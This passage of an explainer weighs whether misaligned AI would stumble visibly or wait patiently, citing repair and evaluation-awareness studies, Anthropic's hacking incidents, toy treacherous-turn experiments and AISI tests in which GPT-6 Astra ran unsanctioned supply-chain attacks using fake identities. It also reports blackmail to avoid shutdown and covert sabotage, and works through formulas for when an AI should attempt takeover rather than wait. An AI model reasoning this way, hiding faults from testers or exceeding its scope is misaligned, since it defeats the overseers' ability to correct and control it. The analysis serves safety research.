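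One such estimate comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons for the increase:

1. More capable AIs are more likely to be seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, partly because they can do more reasoning that humans can't read.
2. People use them for more important work, with more access and less checking.
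3. They are better at gaining power, whether by sabotaging the work their developers give them, by escaping control, or by out-competing humans after they escape.

The second reason makes the upper limit depend partly on trust. A patient AI that does excellent work will tend to receive more access, so waiting can improve its chances even if its skills stay the same. The third reason favors a wider window, because an AI may be able to escape but not to win. Even if a completely reckless company let its AI escape easily, the AI would still have to out-compete humanity, which is much harder.

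Redwood Research also gives rough guesses of the risk if a company makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure is about 5% for AIs that speed up research tenfold, and 25% for AIs just able to do all of it without human help. These figures combine the chance that an AI is misaligned with the harm it could then do, so they do not locate the upper limit exactly. They suggest that risk rises steeply with capability more than it jumps at a single point.

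The guesses measure ability by the speed of AI research, which also helps determine v in the arithmetic above. If the guesses are roughly right, an AI that raises the risk from 0.25% to 5% also shortens the time before the risk rises again.

Redwood Research currently thinks that serious misalignment will probably become plausible, with a chance above 5%, substantially before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. Impatient misaligned AIs would give themselves away during this interval, while patient ones would do good work and gain access. The prediction is less certain if models continue to reason in text that humans can read. Redwood Research thinks the total risk would be much lower in that case, but that serious misalignment might become plausible only once AIs were already very capable and had a great deal of access, which would leave little time for an early failure.

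## The view that early failures will be patched and misread

Christiano's forecast of embezzling and deserting AIs is some of the best support for the stumble view, but he also thought it quite likely that developers would gradually eliminate such failures until the only kind left was an AI waiting patiently to betray people. Whether years of visible failures had worked as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalize from them.

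Someone can expect many early failures and still expect the last one to come as a surprise. This could happen even if developers take every incident seriously and train the model until the bad behavior stops, and on this view that response is part of the problem.

### How repairs could select for patience

Suppose the developer of the accounting agent learns about the payment to the made-up supplier. The developer penalizes the model for the theft during training, then tests it on hundreds of similar temptations until it resists them all. The model may have learned not to steal, or only not to steal where an accountant will look. It would get a perfect score either way, so the developer can't tell from the score which one it learned.

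Ajeya Cotra considers a more extreme case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that trains a powerful model on human ratings of its work, takes only the obvious precautions, and then catches the model trying to seize control. The company's easiest response is to give that behavior a large negative reward, search past records for similar acts and penalize those too, and then invent new temptations to train against. Cotra expects this to dramatically reduce the bad behavior that the company can detect.

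But it also changes which strategy earns the most reward. Anything that humans might later discover and punish is no longer worth the risk, but a takeover still is if it is quick enough to stop humans from changing the rewards. Cotra concludes that penalizing warning signs "would likely select for patience".

She assumes that companies race ahead and do little specifically to prevent takeover, but she chose those assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not as a forecast. Her argument also depends on the model understanding its own training and planning well ahead. A model that came to dislike theft before it could reason about auditors might never look for the patient strategy.

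In his Cold Takes blog post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky describes how the same process might look from inside the industry. Customer service AIs give false information and say offensive things, companies train them not to, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. More capable AIs later fake research data, or break into bank accounts when someone tells them to make money. Companies train against this too, and incidents become rare again. In the story, the AIs used to steal whenever they could, and now steal only when they expect to get away with it permanently.

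An executive in the story has a chart showing that concerning incidents fall sharply as models get more powerful. He proposes extending the line to a model so large that it never has an incident. His colleague replies that the AIs may have become more patient and better at avoiding detection. She adds that researchers once spent about a week on an AI that had stolen money and couldn't explain why it did so. The public in Bostrom's scenario trusts a similar trend, but in this story the repairs help to produce the trend.

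### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model has 1,000 faults. Half are obvious, and each round of testing and repair removes 95% of those that remain. The other half are patient, and each round removes only 5% of them. After n rounds, the number of faults left is

500 × 0.05ⁿ + 500 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Round | Faults removed in the round | Obvious faults left | Patient faults left | All faults left |
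|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.3 | 451 | 453 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.06 | 429 | 429 |

After three rounds, obvious faults have fallen by 99.99%, but total faults have fallen by only 57%. If testers remove exactly the faults they find, the executive's chart would show the number found per round dropping from 500 to 24, or by 95%.

A careful developer could still notice something wrong. Nearly all of the 24 faults removed in the third round were patient ones, and a fourth round would remove about 21 more, so the number removed per round has almost stopped falling. But these signs depend on testers finding 5% of the patient faults each round. If they found 0.1%, three rounds would turn up only one or two patient faults, which people could easily dismiss as flukes.

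The illustration also assumes that a repair removes the fault. On Cotra's argument, some repairs would turn an obvious fault into a patient one. If this happened to a tenth of the obvious faults that developers thought they had removed, the model would have about 520 patient faults after the first round, more than it started with.

### Repairing what nobody understands

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers repair failures badly because they don't understand what they are repairing. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. The engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a silver-plated copper wire that had lost its insulation near a leaky coolant line. They also worked out that the fire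 was so deadly because the cabin held pure oxygen and flammable materials, and because the crew could not open the hatch until they released the pressure, using controls behind the fire. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. Such an alchemist has plenty of warnings but can't tell which substance to stop using. They write that when an AI does something nobody wanted, its developer retrains it until the behavior appears only in fringe cases. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after several notorious cases.

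Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents is a good test of this comparison. In four cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity, reran models from chosen moments with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. It identified two tendencies, recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue its task.

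The investigators could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but they found a probable contributor in how Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, was developed. Anthropic had trained one version of it on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and rewarded it for giving up. It released a different version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now calls this a mistake. Anthropic therefore knows more than the alchemists did, because it can name a kind of training that probably helps, but less than NASA, which could also explain how the wire might start a fire.

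### How people misread failures

Anthropic had the best access to the evidence, but it also misread the incidents at first, in a way that was too favorable to its models. In July 2026 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that answer despite considerable evidence against it. When investigators altered the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

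Anthropic did correct itself, and a month is fast by the standards of the accident investigations that Yudkowsky and Soares admire. They worry more about errors that last. In their supplement, they imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into helping with a biological weapon. After the disaster, AI companies might sincerely reply that the model was too stupid to see through the trick, so the remedy is a smarter model. That lesson would push development in the wrong direction.

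They also worry that people will get used to a warning before it is worth heeding. They call this the *Lemoine effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, when the technology does not yet justify it. Other people correctly dismiss the alarm, and by the time better technology does justify it, they have learned to regard it as silly.

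On this view, people can miss the warning signs without anyone being foolish at any single step. Science fiction had for decades treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line, but language models trained to imitate humans could easily produce that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think Lemoine was right that LaMDA was sentient. They think companies got used to crossing what they call a dull reddish-brown line, and may keep crossing it as it turns redder. Their other examples include an AI research system made by Sakana that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task.

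The effect probably explains reactions to laboratory findings better than reactions to real damage. A new report that a model lied in a test sounds like the last one, but a company whose computers are attacked is unlikely to dismiss the attack because earlier ones were simulated. Anthropic describes the incidents of summer 2026 as "valuable warning shots".

Even close observers might not learn much, because good behavior by an AI fits both Bostrom's view and Goertzel's. Cotra expects successful fixes to be just as ambiguous, and thinks both sides could keep citing the same evidence for years.

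### Failures that an AI stages

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that an AI could stage a failed takeover to make people draw the wrong lesson. People will naturally assume that the AI made a mistake or took a bad gamble. For example, a model might attempt a takeover under one set of instructions and behave well under another, so that its developers come to rely on the second set with more powerful models. Or a model that already has copies of itself on other computers might stage an attempt so that alarmed developers pause their work on rival AIs.

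This extends Bostrom's idea of a reassuring malfunction to the most dramatic kind of warning shot. Lermen's deeper point is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a falling apple measured by a physicist, could understand the experiment, the stakes and what researchers would conclude from each result.

But staging a failure would be risky for the AI. It would attract more investigators and probably lead to retraining, and the AI would have to predict how frightened people would behave. An AI that could do this reliably would be near the top of the capability window or above it. In its incidents, Anthropic found no sign of attempts to evade oversight or of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The possibility of staged failures is a reason not to trust a safety method just because it seemed to stop one attack, but it isn't a good explanation of the failures so far.

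### The reply that faults share causes

The illustration's weakest assumption may be that every fault is separate. A model that fakes results, hides mistakes and flatters its users may do all three because it has learned that looking good is rewarded. Training that changed this underlying habit could remove faults that no tester had found. If each round of repair removed half of the patient faults instead of 5%, because they shared causes with the obvious ones, only about 62 of the original 500 would be left after three rounds.

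Developers can test how broad a repair is by training against one set of failures and then measuring another set that was left out of training. If only the first set improves, the repair was narrow. If both improve, the failures probably have something in common. The test is more informative when the two sets differ more, since a model can pass a close copy of a test by recognizing the pattern.

The best evidence that a repair can be too narrow comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious method. They generated thousands of situations much like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from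 22% to 15%.

Training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its choice in terms of ethics and values. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this data. But training on situations close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in a broader set of held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. This is very close to what the pessimists predict, although the model here could have learned only a narrow rule, without planning anything.

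The same experiments also support the more hopeful reply. The team wrote a different set of examples in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI is never tempted itself, so the examples look unlike the tests. Training on them matched the improvement from the larger set of temptations with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such stories can only reduce blackmail if the behavior they teach and the blackmail have some cause in common.

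### How far repairs have carried over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested repairs on a larger scale by having AIs invent them. The ten failures they chose included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each trial had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

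The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks at once, all measuring the failure they were repairing. Each benchmark's score was the fraction of the gap between the original model and perfect behavior that the repair closed. The researchers combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A repair that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero overall. The researchers also rejected repairs that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

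The researchers kept another benchmark for each of the ten failures hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked repair beat the untrained model on all ten. The repairs the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behavior in almost all of the researchers' simulated conversations. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. However, the agents had many attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

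These are impressive results for failures that people can already measure. But the hidden benchmark always tested the same kind of failure as the visible ones. The results show that a repair for deception reduces deception elsewhere, but the shared-cause reply depends on repairs reducing other kinds of failure too. Repairs that improved only a single benchmark did not generalize even within one kind of failure. Chen and colleagues also warn that reducing one failure can worsen another, and that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark, which is quite likely to be the case for a patient fault.

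Delegating repairs to AIs adds another way to be misled. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Most of the cheats were attempts to get a better score by luck, but a few agents tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of the reported repairs came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and Chen and colleagues note that an AI with a stronger interest in its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

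Anthropic's study of its hacking incidents provides evidence about an unforeseen failure, biased reasoning. The company had not closely tracked this behavior before the incidents, so it had not set out to repair it. It then built 12 scenarios to provoke the behavior, and a grader scored the models from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave a wider range of alignment training to a half-trained version of Mythos 5 that had scored about 5.2. Its score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

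This is a better test of the shared-cause reply than a hidden benchmark, because nobody had this failure in mind when designing the newer models' training. It suggests that broad training can reduce failures that developers don't know about. But Mythos 5 did worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had averaged about 2.4. Anthropic's pre-release tests had rated the two about the same.

A wider search also found new problems after the blackmail rates had fallen. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six companies in simulated jobs and found four other kinds of misbehavior. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with work it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers were looking for failures, so these rates are weak evidence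 about ordinary use. But they do show that a model can do well on last year's tests and still have other faults.

### When a model recognizes the test

Even a withheld failure is a fair test only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it would otherwise. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from scheming. They taught models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

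The researchers could not attribute the whole improvement to better aims. Models that recognized a test behaved better than models that did not. In one experimental run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of those it does. If the share it recognizes rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehavior falls from 9.8% to 7.9% without any real improvement. That is enough to mislead someone comparing two similar models, but much too little to explain a fall from 13% to 0.4%. Awareness alone could explain that fall only if a model that at first recognized no tests came to recognize about 97% of them. The calculation leaves out any unexpressed awareness, and nobody knows how much of that there is.

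Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse. Anthropic recreated its worst incident as a simulation in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better on real systems than they did in this test, or they might convince themselves that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

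Lynch and colleagues found a similar puzzle with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model's, yet it also interfered in secret most often. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs that mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspecting a test changed its behavior. So developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that it always improves behavior.

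More realistic tests would help with most of these problems, and Anthropic has added scenarios based on its incidents to its routine pre-release checks. But Cotra points out that developers cannot safely train or test a model in a situation where human civilization is really vulnerable to it. They can leave theft, blackmail or sabotage out of the repair process and test whether the model still avoids them, but they have to guess from the results whether it would also avoid a takeover.

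## When a misaligned AI would act and when it would wait

Developers can't safely watch a model decide whether to attempt a takeover, but they can work out when an attempt would serve its aims. Suppose that success is worth 1 to an AI and failure is worth 0, because its developers shut it down for good if it fails. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability p. If it waits, its aims must first survive, which they do with probability s, and the later attempt then succeeds with probability q. The aims survive if either the AI or a successor that shares them is still running. Acting now is worth p and waiting is worth s × q, so the AI does better to act now if

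p > s × q.

The right-hand side is the AI's *action threshold*, the lowest chance of success at which it would act now and not wait.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 60% chance if it acts later. If its aims have a 50% chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it waits. If they have only a 5% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 3% chance, so it acts now, though it is no more reckless than in the first case. The two options are equally good when its aims have about an 8% chance of surviving.

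Waiting can greatly improve the chance of success, at least on narrow tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than AISI intended. Still, an AI in Sol's position would have had good reason to leave the attack to Astra if it expected Astra to share its goal.

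Waiting may also pay in the meantime. An AI that wants resources, or partly wants what its users want, gains something by continuing to do its job. Call this gain c, on the same scale as before. The AI now acts only if

p > s × q + c.

A gain of 0.03 raises the threshold in the second case from 3% to 6%, so the AI with a 5% chance would wait instead of acting. An AI that can get 40% of what it wants by complying would act only if its chance of success were above 40%, however poor its later prospects are. This may be a reason to give AIs more of what they want, but doing so would put off clumsy attempts as well as dangerous ones.

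Treating every failure as final is too harsh for small offenses. If nobody notices a failed attempt, the AI is back where it started and can still wait. Let u be the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. Leaving c aside, acting now is then worth

p + (1 − p) × u × s × q.

The AI with a 5% chance now and a 30% value of waiting would then do better to act if u is above about 88%. A failed takeover would rarely be that easy to miss, but a padded invoice might be. Shah and Kokotajlo may have disagreed about small deceptions because they were picturing offenses with very different values of u.

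### Reasons to hurry

Companies replace their models often, which seems to make s very small. But successors count too. If r is the chance of replacement and m is the chance that the replacement has the same aims, then

s = (1 − r) + r × m.

If r is 95% and m is zero, s is 5% and the AI in the example acts. If m is 50%, s is 52.5% and it waits, as it does at any m above about 3.5%. Hubinger expected successors to have similar aims and Shah doubted it, but an AI in this position should leave the attempt to the next model if it thinks Hubinger has even a one in twenty chance of being right. This applies only to an AI that wants a certain outcome and doesn't mind which system brings it about, because an AI that wants to be in charge *itself* gains nothing if a successor wins.

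Retraining can remove an AI's aims without replacing the AI. If each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing them, they have only about a 6% chance of surviving eight rounds. Our AI would then do better to act before the first round than to wait until after the eighth.

Real AIs would have more than two dates to choose from. Suppose an AI's chance of success is 5% if it acts today, 20% in six months, 50% in twelve, 70% in eighteen and 80% in twenty-four. Each month there is some risk that developers remove its aims by retraining or replacing it. The AI picks the date with the highest overall chance, which is the chance of its aims surviving until then multiplied by the chance of success on that date.

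| Monthly risk of removal | Best date to act | Takeover | Failed attempt | Removal before any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Month 18 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| 15% | Month 6 | 8% | 30% | 62% |
| 30% | Today | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Faster removal makes takeover less likely and a failed attempt more likely, and defenders should welcome both. In the first two rows, though, the most common result is that developers remove a dangerous aim by luck, without learning that it was there. They would probably conclude that their models had been fine all along.

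Short-sighted aims are another reason to hurry. If a reward loses half its worth to an AI with each month of delay, a 60% chance of success in six months is worth less than a 1% chance today. Such an AI wouldn't wait, but it might not want to take over at all, since most of the benefits of ruling the world come later. Short-sighted aims lead more naturally to theft, cheating and break-ins than to failed coups.

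In an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant proposed using an AI's haste to catch it. Developers would make the AI's top goal to obtain a secret code that makes it print "I Win" and shut down. The AI would trick someone into revealing the code, or break out and find it, as soon as it could, and researchers could observe a treacherous turn with little harm. Another participant pointed out that the AI might be content to have the code within reach and never use it, and suggested making the goal worth less as time passes. The trap works only on an AI that adopts the goal its developers chose, so it would not catch the misaligned AIs that people worry about.

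Rivals can make even a far-sighted AI hurry. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala considers when an AI might turn against humanity if others could do so first. If two AIs could each dominate the world after enough preparation, each month that one spends preparing gives the other a chance to act first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

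Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success if it acts now and an 80% chance if it acts in a year, but each of five rivals has an independent 25% chance of moving first and ruining its plans. The chance that none of them does is about 24%, so waiting gives the AI about a 19% chance of success, and it acts now. With four rivals, it would wait. But the 25% is a guess about what the rivals will do, and they are guessing about one another too. They can all wait if they expect the others to hold back, but if they expect a rush, they have a reason to join it, as depositors do in a bank run. Several attempts could therefore come within a few weeks of each other after years of calm.

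Sotala also points out that an AI's first hostile act might aim only to win enough independence to resist a stronger AI later, which would take much less power than world domination. He uses the term *major strategic advantage* for enough power to threaten a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million or more deaths. In one of his scenarios, many AIs with bad aims each suspect that some other AI is more capable, so they turn on humans despite poor odds. Humans eventually contain them, but only after catastrophic damage. People would certainly notice such a failure, but it is hard to call it an early warning when the damage is already catastrophic.

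Kokotajlo imagined an AI attempting a takeover with a 1% chance of success. Under the formula, an AI with a 60% chance of succeeding later would take this gamble only if it put the probability of its aims surviving until then below about 1.7% and stood to gain almost nothing by complying. That combination is unusual, so Kokotajlo's 5% credence in something like this happening seems reasonable.

### How many failures come before a success

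Let F be the average number of failures before the first success, when every attempt has the same chance p. If the first attempt succeeds, there are no failures. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, there has been one failure and everything starts again. So

F = (1 − p) × (1 + F), which gives F = (1 − p) / p.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average failures before the first success | Chance that the first attempt succeeds |
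|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1% |
| 5% | 19 | 5% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 90% |

AIs that act at a 5% chance of success would therefore give people many failed attempts to study, while AIs that wait for a 90% chance would usually give them none. The averages overstate the typical number of failures before the first success a little, because a few very long runs of failure pull them up. At a 5% chance per attempt, the first success comes within fourteen attempts slightly more than half the time.

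An AI acts on what it believes about its chances, which may be wrong. Suppose it waits until it thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but the true figure is 30%. It expects AIs like it to fail an average of 0.11 times before one succeeds, but they will actually fail an average of 2.3 times. An AI that makes the opposite mistake, believing it has a 30% chance when it has a 90% chance, keeps doing its job, so nobody sees the mistake.

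The AIs that act first will tend to be those that overestimate their chances of success. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 30% chance of succeeding but will act only if they think it is above 70%. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each AI then has about a 2% chance of overestimating by enough to act, and the chance that at least one does is about 90%. Copies of a single model would probably make similar errors, though, so the number of independent estimates might be closer to five than to 100.

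The failure formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they might not be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no existing safeguard can stop a certain kind of attack, and a 70% chance that one of them always will. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success as far as anyone can tell. But either the first attempt succeeds or none does, so a failure never comes before a success.

It also assumes that defenders learn nothing. If they learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, a 30% chance on the first attempt falls to 15% on the second, 7.5% on the third and so on. The chance that any attempt ever succeeds is then about 49%, whereas without learning one is certain to succeed eventually. Of those 49 percentage points, 30 come from the first attempt, which defenders face before they have any failure to learn from.

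AIs may improve too. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 20%, 40%, 80% and then 100% over five attempts, there are about two failures on average before a success, compared with nine if the chance stays at 10%. So the number of warnings depends on whether defenders or attackers improve faster between attempts, and on whether anyone recognizes the failures as attempts by misaligned AI.

### Toy models of the turn

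Nothing so far shows that a real system would learn to wait. Researchers have tried to find out using very small systems. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a world borrowed from a *Legend of Zelda* video game, in which a shopkeeper rewards an agent with hearts for putting crystals in a hole. The agent would get more hearts by taking over the shopkeeper's heart machine, so the shopkeeper surrounds himself and the machine with ice and keeps a button that kills the agent. But some crystals are also behind ice, and to reach them the agent needs a bow that can also shoot the shopkeeper.

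Armstrong points out that these precautions make misbehavior harder and rarer, but the misbehavior that remains is worse. Before the shopkeeper installed the wall and the button, the agent could misbehave by walking over to the machine, but afterward it has to kill him first. Cotra similarly argues that penalties select for patience.

He then shows how an agent might come to deceive others without ever setting out to. The shopkeeper can inspect the agents' code, though he can't understand all of it, and he copies the agents that please him. If being rude to other characters gets crystals faster, but the shopkeeper shuts down any agent he catches being rude, the agents that do best are rude in ways he can't detect. Over many generations they become very good at hiding what drives them, so when something dangerous eventually develops, it is hidden too. An agent that became dangerous before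 it learned to hide would soon be shut down.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its weakest step may be the inference from hiding rudeness to hiding anything at all. Ofria's organisms also evolved to hide something from him, but only the trait he was selecting against.

*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) implements Armstrong's world as a program. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent's arrows kill the shopkeeper half the time, and the agent loses as much as ten hearts for a failed shot. For the last 100, it has a better bow that never fails. It loses a hundred hearts if it tries to use the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive. After 2,000 episodes, the agent had learned to deliver crystals in the first half and kill the shopkeeper every time in the second.

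The threshold formula gives the same answer. The agent has a 50% chance now and a 100% chance later, and nobody removes it in between, so its threshold is 100% and it should wait. But the agent learned this by trying things, losing hearts and adjusting, not by working it out in advance. One reader objected that a real treacherous turn requires an AI to predict the benefit *before* it does anything suspicious, and that an agent that misbehaves openly over many trials is what Goertzel predicted. Another reply suggested thinking of the first 1,999 episodes as taking place in the agent's imagination. Trazzi said that his agent had neither modeled the supervisor nor concealed its intentions.

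Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Trazzi's agent had memorized one exact sequence of moves and failed completely if it started from a different square. They then trained neural networks on a version of the game with random positions, where killing the shopkeeper with the better bow always earned a higher reward than delivering the goods. The networks still didn't learn the treacherous turn. They stopped exploring once they had learned to make deliveries, so they never found the higher reward for betrayal.

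The researchers could produce the behavior only by directly training for it. They rewarded the network for deliveries in games where it never had the better bow, and for killing the shopkeeper in games where it had the bow from the start. When the network then received the bow partway through a game, it switched from making deliveries to killing the shopkeeper in 75% to 89% of games, across three versions of the training.

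These experiments support Goertzel for agents that learn only from their own experience. Such an agent has to betray someone, and probably fail, before it can learn when betrayal works. A penalty for each failure may then teach it never to try. But a language model has already read about betrayal. When readers pressed Trazzi on how an agent could foresee a supervisor's reaction without having tried anything, he said that it might have read about it in books or on Wikipedia, though he could not build such an agent in 2018.

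### Whether today's models wait

Current models often don't wait. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulated cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra, for which AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The software was outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

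GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, and that Astra justified its attacks by arguing that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

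OpenAI's own testing suggests the opposite. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be right, because a model may respect limits in the situations its developer tests and ignore them in others, especially when it has just read that the permitted routes failed.

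AISI's main figure also depends on skill, because it counts only completed attacks. If both models had attempted attacks equally often, Astra's completion rate would have to be about 4.6 times the other model's to explain the difference. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

The 29.2% is little evidence that misaligned AI in general is too rash to wait, because Astra was, as far as anyone can tell, trying to finish the task in front of it. A model with nothing to wait for has a threshold close to zero and will try anything that might work. A model with the same abilities might behave differently if its aim could wait until next year. AISI explained an earlier incident in a similar way. It had compared seven models over 122 runs of a hacking exercise, and agents took unauthorized action against real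 people and organizations. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI said the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given.

The result is evidence against Astra being a careful schemer. A careful schemer would have had good reason to behave well in front of government testers, and it probably wouldn't have asked them for permission. GPT-5.5's clean record is harder to interpret. The model may have respected the limits or lacked the skill to finish an attack, but a misaligned model waiting for a better opportunity would have produced the same record.

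Astra also showed some patience within its attacks. According to Punto Informatico, Astra created false identities, sent harmless contributions to the software project and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the simulated reviewer approved the malicious code. The model built trust because it needed that trust later, so a model can already carry out the treacherous turn that Bostrom described, on a very small scale. Nobody has shown an AI doing this for an aim of its own that outlasts the task.

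AISI gives two reasons to be cautious about its results. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, although AISI thinks it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside one. The tests also drew on earlier incidents, and AISI says finding failures no previous model has shown remains an urgent open problem. A patient AI's first takeover attempt would be such a failure.

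The threshold suggests that testers could look for patience by varying the replacement date they give a model and comparing its behavior. An AI that weighs its prospects should behave worse when it expects developers to remove its aims soon than when it expects to last, while a model that only wants to finish its task should behave the same in both cases. Tests in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down already cover the most desperate case. The comparison would work only if the model believed the date, and a patient AI that recognized the test would keep complying.

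## How far errors limit long plans

An AI that decides to act still has to carry out its plan. Suppose each step succeeds with probability r, however the other steps went, and a single failed step ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability

P = rⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a plan of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a plan of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing, it needs an error rate of about 0.7 divided by the number of steps, so a plan twice as long requires half the error rate.

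A takeover would presumably take many steps, which is a good reason to expect early misaligned AIs to be bad at it. But by the same formula, a small gain in reliability can turn a plan that nearly always fails into one that usually works. At 99.9% reliability per step, the agent would finish the 500-step plan 61% of the time.

### A 32-step attack

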